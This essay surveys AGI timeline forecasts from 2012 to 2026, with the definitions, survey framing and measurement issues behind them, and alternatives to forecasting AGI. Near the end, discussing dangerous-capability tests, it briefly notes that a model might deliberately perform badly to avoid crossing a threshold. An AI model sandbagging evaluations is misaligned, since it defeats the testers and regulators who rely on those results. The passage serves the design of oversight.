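AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates come from the Hungarian business publication Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which adds that the gap between the questions is still unexplained. About 10% of the invited researchers replied. AI Impacts thinks the survey probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it sampled. The new HLMI date of 2042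 therefore reflects what mostly academic researchers thought before the progress of 2025 and 2026.

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. If both questions measured the same belief about AI, the dates should have moved in the same direction.

### Why the answers might differ

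In the surveys, only the people asked about HLMI had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who feared a major war might therefore give a later date for full automation.

This assumption probably explains only a small part of the gap. In Adamczewski's table of the 2023 results, the probability of HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, about when the probability of full automation reaches 50%. For the assumption alone to explain that difference, respondents would have to put a 37.5% chance on a disruption severe enough to prevent HLMI by then, since 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5. A few may have been that pessimistic, but the average respondent probably was not.

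The order of the questions may matter more. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a surgeon's work may picture the difficulties more vividly than someone asked only about "every task". The occupations respondents named most often were in computing and mathematics, their own field.

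In an earlier version of the paper, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents might have assumed occupations include physical work but tasks do not. If so, or if respondents thought about adoption despite the instruction not to, they applied different standards to occupations and tasks, although the survey did not. People may therefore answer a different question from the one asked, even when the definition is careful.

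The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *AI Impacts Survey* that respondents may expect people to keep AI out of at least one job, or at least one person to go on working. Either would be a reason to expect that full automation will never happen in practice, but not to think it infeasible, so this explanation works only if respondents also ignored the instruction to judge feasibility.

Another survey question provides a little evidence about which answer is closer to what researchers think about progress in general. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. Extrapolating that rate gave a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation. But each forecast covered only the respondent's own area, which may be easier than the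 rest. The same people may also be too optimistic about both tasks and their own research.

The HLMI answers are not entirely consistent either. The 2023 survey also asked when AI could do each of 39 specific tasks, and the longest forecast was 27 years, for solving a famous open problem in mathematics. The forecast for HLMI, which covers every task, was only 24 years. The looser standard for specific tasks should have produced earlier dates, since a task counted as feasible if a leading laboratory could build an AI for it within a year. Human mathematicians haven't solved these problems either, so AI could outperform them without doing so, which may explain part of the gap.

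### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

Dates also move with the question format, even when the definition is worded the same way. AI Impacts asked half of its respondents for the years by which they would give HLMI a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. It asked the other half how likely HLMI was within 10, 20 and 40 years. In principle, both formats describe the same curve of probability over time.

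In 2023, the people who named years put the 50% point for HLMI in 2040, while those who named probabilities put it in 2057. That 17-year gap is slightly larger than the 10 to 15 years by which Sarma and colleagues estimate framing can move a date.

The difference also appears for much narrower milestones, such as replacing retail salespeople. The median person who named probabilities gave that a 50% chance by 2043. According to Adamczewski, about 85% of those who named years said the chance would reach 50% by 2043 or earlier.

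Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups who read the same definition but disagreed. One possible reason is that one format makes doubt easier to express. A person who thinks HLMI may never arrive can easily write 0% for each of the three periods. If asked for a year, the same person has to invent one, and may choose a date within the next century because the year 5000 would look silly.

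Among respondents who gave a number of years until a 50% chance of full automation, the average answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70. A few enormous answers can make an average of years useless, so AI Impacts averages probabilities instead.

### How much depends on combining the answers

Averaging probabilities avoids that problem but can hide disagreement. Suppose seven out of ten people give full automation by 2060 no chance and the other three give it a 90% chance. The average is 27%, which none of them estimated. The median is zero, which matches the majority's estimate but doesn't reflect the minority's.

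The actual answers resemble this example. Adamczewski found that for the years 2080 and 2100, respondents fell into two large groups, one giving full automation a probability near zero and the other treating it as almost certain. The median date of 2116 therefore reflects the balance between the two groups, not a typical researcher's expectation that the last job will become automatable in the 2110s.

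He proposes combining HLMI and full automation, treating them as two attempts to measure the same thing. He also takes the median probability for each year instead of the average, and fits more flexible curves to people's answers. This gives a 20% chance of full automation of tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. The people, answers and definitions are the same, but the headline date moves 26 years, from 2047 to 2073.

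Whether 2073 is a better date depends on why the two questions got such different answers. If respondents thought both questions described the same event but were swayed by the wording, combining the answers could cancel some of the error. If they had different events in mind, such as the automation of desk work in one case and of all work in the other, the combined date doesn't refer to either event. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in combining the questions, and very low confidence that the median is better than the average. He is much more confident that a summary should show the range of opinion.

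He also found evidence that people cite the HLMI date far more often than the date for full automation. A reader who has heard only that "AI researchers expect human-level AI by 2047" doesn't know that a slightly different question in the same survey produced a date of 2116.

### A higher bar and an earlier survey

The AI Impacts surveys do include one clearly higher bar than HLMI. Respondents estimated when AI would be vastly better than humans in all professions, which is close to many definitions of superintelligence. In 2023, the median estimates were a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within 30 years. A straight line between those points reaches 50% after about 24 years. These researchers thus expected the step from HLMI to superintelligence to take far longer than Lifland and Kokotajlo do, even though HLMI is already a very high bar.

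Comparing different surveys is harder. Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey set a lower bar, asking only about most professions, and its median respondent gave a 50% chance by 2040. The 2016 AI Impacts survey asked about every task, and the corresponding date was 2061.

A stricter definition should lead to a later date, so the difference is in the expected direction, but the 21 years can't all be attributed to the definition. The two surveys questioned different groups of people. Müller and Bostrom also asked only for years, the format that produced much earlier dates in the later surveys. They reported the median answer instead of fitting and averaging curves.

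In a closer comparison, the half of the 2023 respondents who named years put HLMI in 2040, the same date Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given a decade earlier for a much easier standard. Researchers had probably become more optimistic about AI in the meantime, but the dates don't show it because the later definition was stricter.

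## Why do forecasts made in 2026 range from the late 2020s to 2050 and beyond?

The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in his *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the prediction does not define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone could score it a year later. Much later dates came from a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate. Its expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050, and its superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting political events, gave 2047.

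Most other forecasters do name a bar, but they choose different ones. Some also attach a condition to their date.

| Forecaster | Bar | Stated condition | Date | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 | November 2026 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | Presumably the same | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
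| Zvi Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | No slowdown | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 | November 2026 |
| Nathan Benaich | Not given | None | 2027 | October 2026 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated coder | None | Median of mid-2028 | April 2026 |
| Shane Legg | Minimal AGI | None | 50% by 2028, reportedly raised to 65% | September and November 2026 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general system | None | Median of August 2028 | July 2026 |
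| Demis Hassabis | Full range of human cognitive abilities | None | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
| Shane Legg | Full AGI | None | Three to six years after minimal AGI | December 2025 |
| Metaculus | General system, including robotics | None | Median of October 2032 | July 2026 |
| FRI superforecasters | Better than top professionals at 90% of non-physical work | AGI arrives before 2100 | Median of 2047 | April–May 2026 |
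| FRI experts | Same | Same | Median of 2050 | April–May 2026 |

The latest AI Impacts survey stretches the range further, with 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for full automation of labor.

### Two founders, two meanings of AGI

Legg has given 2028 as his date for AGI since 2009, and repeated it in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. But he defines more than one level of AGI. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he says minimal AGI can do at least the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Full AGI covers everything human minds can achieve, including new theories in physics and great symphonies. Superintelligence is far beyond that, although Legg admits that every definition of it he has tried has had significant problems.

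He gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later, which would be between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028. He gave no date for superintelligence but expected it, partly because a data centre can use ten million times as much power as a human brain.

Legg's minimal AGI is harder to reach than the name suggests. He would first test a system on a large set of tasks where typical human performance is known, and a single failure would disqualify it. If it passed, a team that could examine its inner workings would spend a month or two looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. Just one of the trivial failures that Toby Walsh expects of Astra would disqualify it under this test, whereas Morris and colleagues require competence only at most tasks.

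In September 2026, the broadcaster CNA, summarising a Financial Times interview, reported that Legg was still "comfortable" with a 50% chance by 2028. In late November, the business magazine Inc. Russia reported that he had raised the figure to 65%. The magazine refers simply to AGI, but the 50% was for minimal AGI, so the new figure presumably is too. "By 2028" can mean before the year begins or before it ends, which matters a good deal when the forecast looks only a year or two ahead.

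Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg and now runs it, had similar expectations to Legg's but used "AGI" for a later stage. According to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026), Hassabis said in December 2025, the same month Legg's interview with the 2028 date came out, that AGI could still be five to ten years away, or 2030 to 2035. He uses "AGI" for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. That is close to Legg's full AGI, which Legg expected between 2031 and 2034.

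Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test Hassabis has proposed, in which researchers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hardly anyone alive in 1911 could have done that, so a system could meet Legg's minimal bar and still fail this test.

Hassabis has since moved his date closer. By May 2026 he was suggesting around 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. The later end of his range moved six years earlier in ten months. Tom's Guide attributes part of this to progress in AI agents, so he seems to have changed his view of the technology, not his definition. He also acknowledged that he chose some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. He attached no probability to his dates, so they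 can't be read as medians. Free Press Journal notes that news outlets disagree about what his earlier estimates were.

Hassabis's latest date is two to six years earlier than Legg's range for full AGI. That may not be a real disagreement either, because Legg gave his range ten months before Hassabis's October interview and has reportedly since become more optimistic about minimal AGI.

### The two Metaculus questions

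In July 2026, the median Metaculus forecast was August 2028 for a "weakly general" system and October 2032 for a general one. Each question requires a single system to pass four tests.

| | Weakly general system | General system |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for chatbots | A two-hour Turing test in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
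| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas, the puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | High scores on exam questions from many fields |
| Technical skill | 75th percentile on SAT mathematics, working from images of the pages | High scores on programming problems |
| Learning or acting | Explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car with a robot, following instructions |

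The robotics requirement probably accounts for much of the four-year gap. Legg expects that robots will not be able to replace plumbers in the short to medium term, even if AI improves quickly at purely cognitive work. Assembling a model car is easier than repairing a burst pipe, but it still takes dexterity. The longer conversation is also harder to fake, because judges can check whether the machine has learned something they explained an hour earlier.

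The forecast date for the weaker system has moved later while AI models have improved. The date for the general system has also moved later, from July 2032 (as forecast in August 2025) to October 2032 (as forecast in July 2026). A forecast can move later simply because time passes, so these changes may not reflect growing pessimism.

Suppose forecasters give a system an 8% chance of arriving within a year, and it doesn't arrive. The later dates, which had 92% of the probability, now have all of it. The new median is the date that splits that 92% in half, by which the forecasters had previously given a 54% chance (8% + 46%). The August 2025 forecast for the general system put a quarter of the probability in the nine and a half years between its median, July 2032, and December 2041. If that probability was spread evenly, moving from 50% to 54% would delay the median by about a year and a half.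 If more of it fell in the earlier years, the delay would be shorter, but probably still more than three months. The median actually moved by three months, so the forecasters had probably become more optimistic. The remaining wait until the median date also fell, from almost seven years to a little over six.

The same effect is stronger for the weaker system, because forecasters expect it sooner. If they had given it a 20% chance of arriving within the year and it didn't arrive, their new median would be the date by which they had previously given it a 60% chance of arriving.

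The exact wording of the tests may also have delayed the weaker date. A qualifying system must have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, and most models presumably had more because developers train them on so much of the internet. SAT mathematics should be easy for Astra, given its FrontierMath score, but this rule might still disqualify it. The system must also be integrated enough to explain its answers and report on its progress in the game, so a developer can't just connect four specialised programs.

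Metaculus accepts either an official test or a confident, credible statement from the developers that an existing system meets the criteria. But a company has little to gain from training a special model or making a formal statement to settle a Metaculus question. If judges later decide that a system qualified, the official date is when a publicly available source first described the system and its capabilities.

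Someone who thinks an existing model already has the necessary abilities still has to guess whether anyone will demonstrate them and which announcement would count. The median of August 2028 combines forecasts of what AI can do with forecasts of whether anyone will bother to prove it, and readers can't separate the two using the date alone.

### From an automated coder to an automated researcher

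The AI Futures Project's milestones are narrower than AGI but have no public test. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

One reason, besides Kokotajlo's shorter task-length requirement, was that they now thought the length of tasks AI can complete was doubling faster. Their median estimate of the doubling time had been 5.5 months. Kokotajlo cut it to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. If an automated coder was still eight doublings away, Kokotajlo's change would make it arrive a year earlier.

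By August the group was less satisfied with this method. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that it is unclear what task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does. The group added a method that measures coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the group subtracts 1 and estimates how fast the remainder doubles. For example, if AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. If the remainder doubles every six months, it reaches 4 after a year and a half, and engineers are then five times as fast as they would be without AI. The group's dates became slightly earlier after this revision.

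The forecasts changed much more in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. An AI that can do all AI research can also do the coding, so on this view the automated coder should also arrive no later than 2027.

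A METR report published on 5 November was the main reason. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that, on well-specified tests, its AI was improving about twice as fast as in previous years. METR would not be surprised if the true figure was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

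Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times (2 to the power of 0.8), five months ahead of their *AI 2027* scenario. The same calculation gives 1.2 times at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 times at the high end.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted the most important data. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data was proprietary and could help competitors. He agreed with many of the report's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Ajeya Cotra of METR called for far more and better evidence. Lifland and colleagues published their update quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

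Their date also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 if there is no slowdown, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it. The overall chance is 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%, so the possibility of a slowdown alone changes a 2027 arrival from likely to unlikely.

Mowshowitz read the same report and uses the same milestone. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%", and says he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thinks some people are overreacting to the report, partly because they should have changed their forecasts months earlier. The disagreement is real but may be small. If one person gives a 55% chance of reaching the milestone by the end of 2027 and another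 gives 45%, their medians fall on either side of New Year's Day 2028 and could be only weeks apart.

### What the 2050 date means

FRI surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Lee reports that FRI defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. This definition is much harder to meet than Legg's minimal AGI, which only has to do what people can typically do. It is easier to meet than HLMI in two respects, because it leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people.

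The cost allowance doesn't change the date much. If computing costs keep falling as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, going from five times human cost to equal cost would take at most about 14 months.

The published medians are conditional. They say when AGI will arrive if it arrives before 2100, and the experts' median estimate of the chance that it will, as judged by most of the panel, was 80%. For a single forecaster with those two views, the chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. To find the year in which the overall chance reaches 50%, let F be the chance that AGI has arrived by that year, on the assumption that it comes before 2100:

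0.8 × F = 0.5

F = 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625

The unconditional median is therefore the 62.5th percentile of the conditional forecast. It falls after 2050, by an amount that depends on how the remaining probability is spread over later dates. In the following table, half the conditional probability falls by 2050 and the other half is spread evenly from 2050 to 2100.

| Chance of AGI before 2100 | Percentile of the conditional forecast | Unconditional median |
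|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50th | 2050 |
| 90% | 56th | 2056 |
| 80% | 62.5th | 2062 |
| 70% | 71st | 2071 |
| 60% | 83rd | 2083 |
| 50% | 100th | 2100 |

If the second half of the probability falls entirely between 2050 and 2070 instead, an 80% chance of arrival gives an unconditional median of 2055. Removing the condition might therefore make the experts' date five to twelve years later. Someone who thinks AGI has less than a 50% chance of arriving before 2100 has no median date this century.

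This calculation is only approximate for a group, because the 80% and the 2050 may come from different people. Suppose a panel has three members. The first gives AGI a 95% chance of arriving before 2100, with a conditional median of 2070. The second gives 80% and 2030, and the third gives 40% and 2050. The group medians are 80% and 2050, as in the FRI survey. But the first member's unconditional median is a little after 2070, the second's is in the 2030s, and the third has none before 2100. The middle answer is therefore after 2070, later than the 2055 or 2062 calculated from the group medians.

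### How much is real disagreement?

Legg says that people whose dates for AGI differ from his are often using a different definition, and that he sometimes agrees with them about what will happen. He originally proposed the term as a name for a field of research, and thinks he perhaps should have defined it when people began asking for dates. His dates for his own two bars are three to six years apart. The Metaculus medians are about four years apart, though perhaps partly because different people answered each question.

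Definitions cannot explain the largest gap in the table. The AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This milestone requires AI to at least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is at least as demanding as FRI's standard except on cost. A more demanding milestone should take longer to reach, yet the AI Futures Project expects its milestone about 20 years before FRI's experts expect AGI.

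The cost limit adds too little time to explain the gap. Even if the first AI of this kind cost 100 times as much as a person, its cost would fall to five times a person's in a little over two years if it halved every six months. FRI's condition makes the gap harder to explain, because without it the experts' date would be later. The AI Futures Project's condition may explain part of the gap, but only if FRI's experts expected governments or companies to hold AI back for a very long time.

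Some of the difference comes from when people answered. FRI's panel replied months before OpenAI released Astra and METR published its report on Anthropic. After that report, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved by about three years. If the FRI panel's median had moved by as much, it would still be in the late 2040s.

Forecasts also depend on who makes them. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when company leaders predicted something within six months, a reasonable estimate would have been six to 18 months. Stretching Hassabis's two to three years in the same way gives 2028 to 2035.

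This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress over the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about 2050, because AI can exceed expectations on existing tests and still struggle with the abilities it lacks. It also doesn't show that the experts' AGI forecasts will be more accurate than those of the superforecasters, who gave a slightly earlier date.

Several forecasters who expect rapid progress also rely on the same evidence. Mother Jones describes the AI safety community as a small world, and many of its members revised their forecasts in response to the same METR report. Their agreement would support a date in 2027 more strongly if they had used separate data.

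Sarma and colleagues conclude that unclear definitions cause some of the disagreement about AGI but not all of it. Even people with similar training who work at the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Lifland and Kokotajlo are a mild example. They built their forecasting model together and use the same definition of a superhuman AI researcher, but before November their median forecasts were a year or more apart.

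Sarma and colleagues group the remaining disputes under whether current methods can reach AGI, how fast AI's abilities will grow and how fast society will adopt AI. The AI Futures Project and FRI's experts both forecast ability, so the speed of adoption can't explain the gap between their forecasts. METR's evidence concerns the growth of ability, but only at one company and on well-specified tests. Forecasters could accept METR's estimate and still disagree about whether the same acceleration will spread from AI research to law, teaching and management. Expecting it to spread could reasonably lead to a date before 2030, while expecting progress to slow where good work is harder to recognise could lead to 2050.

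## Should forecasters stop asking when AGI will arrive?

Some researchers think arguing over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050 is a waste of effort, because its arrival is the wrong thing to forecast. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this case in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, the goal of the Manhattan Project. Nobody could doubt that a bomb had exploded, and its use helped to end a war quickly. They expect that nobody will be able to identify the moment AGI arrives, and that its arrival will have no immediate effect on the world.

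Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI's effect would be slow because businesses would need decades to adopt AI, as they did with electricity and computing. They also distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which depends on the access people give it. For example, an AI capable of running a laboratory can't do so until someone connects it to one.

They find a flaw in each common kind of definition and conclude that people will only be able to recognise AGI in retrospect. Some definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's Charter, depend on AI's effect on the world, which developers can't test in a laboratory. For example, an AI can't do a medical researcher's whole job if society doesn't let it experiment on patients. Other definitions require human-like understanding, which is hard to observe. Most rely on benchmarks, but developers can improve a score without making a system more useful.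 Their conclusion is too strong for narrower claims about ability, since *GDPval* tests AI on professional tasks without waiting for companies to adopt it. But no such test shows how an AI would cope with a hospital's patients, staff and rules.

In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that they could be wrong about recursive self-improvement, which might cause sudden changes, and they wanted early warning systems for it. They argued that definitions of AGI don't provide that warning. An AI might do most jobs without speeding up AI research, or speed up AI research while being bad at most jobs. METR later estimated that AI at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI itself. This estimate makes the possibility of recursive self-improvement much more important and is a reason to forecast it, though not necessarily AGI.

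### Who benefits from a vague term?

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, warn of an "illusion of consensus", in which people who all say "AGI" wrongly assume that they want the same thing. They argue that vagueness also leads to bad science, because researchers who haven't said what they are testing can interpret many different results as success. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from handling a variety of tasks to coping with data that a model never saw in training. It recommends that researchers pursue several specific goals and involve more people from outside the field in choosing them.

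Someone could agree that AGI is a bad goal and still want to know when the companies pursuing it will succeed. But the illusion of consensus, in which people seem to agree because they use the same term for different things, is a problem for forecasters too. Benaich's "AGI 2027", for example, came without a definition of AGI.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* gives a reason why better AI may not settle the dispute. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called some terms essentially contested, meaning that their users permanently disagree about how to apply them because applying them involves a value judgement. "Democracy" is a common example, since two people can agree on every fact about a country's elections and still disagree about whether it is democratic. Similarly, two people might agree on all of Astra's test results but disagree about whether it is AGI, because one cares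 most about learning and the other about useful work.

The paper claims only that AGI partly fits Gallie's account. Gallie also required rival users of a term to recognise a shared example, and the paper leaves open whether users of "AGI" do. Even if the fit were perfect, people could still forecast the answer to a precisely worded question. For example, Metaculus users can predict when a robot will assemble a model car without agreeing on what AGI means.

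Whoever defines AGI decides when a company can claim to have reached it, which can affect the company's market value and the timing of regulation. Large sums can depend on the definition, as in the Microsoft contract. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI staff debated whether publishing a paper on measuring AI progress could make it harder for the company to declare AGI. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that the promise of imminent AGI is already skewing debates about AI's effects on society. To make such interests visible, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* proposes recording who wrote each definition, who gains from it, who certifies that a system meets it and who can change it.

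Sam Altman's statements show how flexible the term AGI is. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The same month, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said he preferred OpenAI's five levels of progress. At a conference that year, AI Magazine (2025) reports, he said declaring AGI in 2026 or 2028 mattered far less than continued exponential progress. In summer 2025 he called AGI "not a super-useful term".

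A year later, Altman predicted AGI again. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports that he told TIME OpenAI would have a system he considered AGI before the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the company's head of research, estimated that it was about 80% of the way there, although there is no agreed scale for measuring that. Altman's forecast depends on what he considers AGI, so only he can say whether it came true.

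Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told Goldman that Altman had dismissed the term to help OpenAI avoid regulation. Goldman also mentions that GPT-5 had just disappointed people who expected a breakthrough, a more ordinary reason for the industry's retreat from the word. Altman's motive isn't clear from his remarks, but a company could benefit from promising AGI to investors and calling the term meaningless when regulators ask.

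### The case for keeping the question

If Tegmark is right, dropping the term could help AI companies avoid scrutiny. The term also covers real-world flexibility, which Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, considers historically central to AGI and distinguishes from high benchmark scores. Separate forecasts for coding, law and teaching would not show when a single system will be able to handle unfamiliar problems in all three. The writer Jasmine Sun compares many definitions in *agi (disambiguation)* and concludes that AGI is better understood as an aspiration of the AI community than as a technical milestone. Such an aspiration can be useful to researchers even if nobody can predict when it will be achieved.

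Vague terms can also rank things. There is no exact height at which a person becomes tall, but we can still tell which of two people is taller. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 in all ten domains of *A Definition of AGI*, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. The weights affect the ranking only when each system is better in some domain. But a ranking can't tell us when a system will count as AGI, because that depends on where the threshold is set.

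Another argument for keeping the question is that repeating it shows how opinion changes. AI Impacts has asked about HLMI and full automation since 2016. The forecast dates for both moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which Sarma and colleagues consider a robust sign of changing expectations, although the two dates had moved in opposite directions before that.

A critic can fairly reply that this continuity comes from repeating the same questions, neither of which has to use the word "AGI". Researchers can keep asking about HLMI to track how opinion changes, without treating the answer as a deadline for governments or businesses.

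Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that even a careful definition of AGI would not stop people from exaggerating, because people now attach so many hopes and fears to the word. They do credit Morris and colleagues with separating several of the disagreements behind the term, and they concede that future definitions might avoid the problems they describe. But a new word can be misused too. Goldman reports that some people in the industry now talk of domain-specific "superintelligences", although superintelligence is usually defined as not being limited to one domain.

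### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

In 2025 RAND tested how people might advise the American government in an AGI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots, in which participants discuss the crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor and recommend how the president should respond. First, they learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American AI company asks for direct government support because it has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI.

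The participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

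A definition could plausibly have this effect. An adviser who takes AGI to mean an AI as capable as the median office worker might expect years of economic competition, while one who takes it to mean an AI that can automate weapons research might treat the 12 months as a deadline. But participants in the exercises used their own definitions instead of being assigned them, so people who already feared China may have chosen more alarming ones.

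Narayanan and Kapoor claim that a company's announcement of AGI has no implications for policymakers, but in the scenario officials have to respond to one. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the officials would be making the mistake they warn against. They expect AI abilities to spread quickly between countries, and think a lead of a few months matters little if adoption takes decades. The participants also wanted the government to be able to assess such claims itself, which would be useful whether or not Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

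Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios when the first report came out, and RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now reports hundreds of simulations. In a later report, also called *Infinite Potential* (2026), Shenk, Chessen and colleagues describe ten exercises with 119 participants, in which an AI-generated virus is accidentally released and causes a pandemic. Officials could respond to the pandemic without deciding whether the AI that designed the virus was AGI.

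### What could forecasters ask instead?

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of asking when AGI will arrive. Governments would decide in advance which observable events would make them reconsider their plans, and would use different evidence for different decisions.

| What to forecast | Who could judge it | Decision it could inform | What it would not show |
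|---|---|---|---|
| Automation of AI research | AI companies, or auditors with access to their records | When to strengthen oversight of AI companies | Whether AI can do other work |
| Task length at a stated reliability | Independent testers such as METR | Which work to give to AI, and how closely to check it | Whether anyone uses AI for that work |
| Dangerous capabilities | Company safety teams and government testers | Whether to release a model, and with what safeguards | How general the model is |
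| Economic growth or employment | National statistics offices | Spending on retraining and benefits | What unreleased AI can do |

**Automation of AI research** would give the earliest warning of the sudden change that Narayanan and Kapoor consider possible. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. OpenAI would be judging its own success unless it let outsiders examine its internal work. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider their plans if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, but it used its own models for the ratings.

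A company trying to impress investors could raise such a figure by dividing routine work into many small tasks, and one trying to avoid regulation could lower it by having a person approve every result. Automation's effect on progress is also easy to misjudge. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only twice as fast, but if AI did 90%, it would go ten times as fast.

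Task length means little without a stated reliability. Suppose an AI completes half of all 16-hour tasks and is equally likely to fail in each hour it works. Its chance of completing a task of t hours is then 0.5^(t/16). It would complete about 80% of five-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. An employer who can easily check the results might accept 80% reliability, while a hospital might need 99%.

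Developers could inflate their results by training a model on tasks similar to those in the test. Sarma and colleagues report that models often reach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years, and recommend private tests and new questions every month. Doing this with long tasks is expensive, since the testers also need to know how long each one takes a person.

An AI can be dangerous without being general. For example, it might be able to find and exploit unknown software flaws even if it can't teach a class. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI called Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Axios reported that the company would limit access to Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI could make that decision without settling whether Astra was AGI.

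A company might avoid crossing such a threshold by testing its model half-heartedly or rewriting the threshold, and a model might deliberately perform badly on the tests. Independent testers make this harder, but only if they have enough access and time. Sarma and colleagues add that testers should check whether an ability changes the existing risk. A program that finds software flaws, for example, may help defenders as much as attackers.

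**Economic growth and employment** figures are the hardest for AI companies to manipulate but also the hardest to interpret. An employer might blame AI for redundancies it would have made anyway, and a recession could hide the gains from AI. The figures also arrive late. Sarma and colleagues think workforce policy can wait for observed effects such as job losses. Security policy has to be made earlier, because an AI could help with a serious attack long before it had any visible effect on national income.

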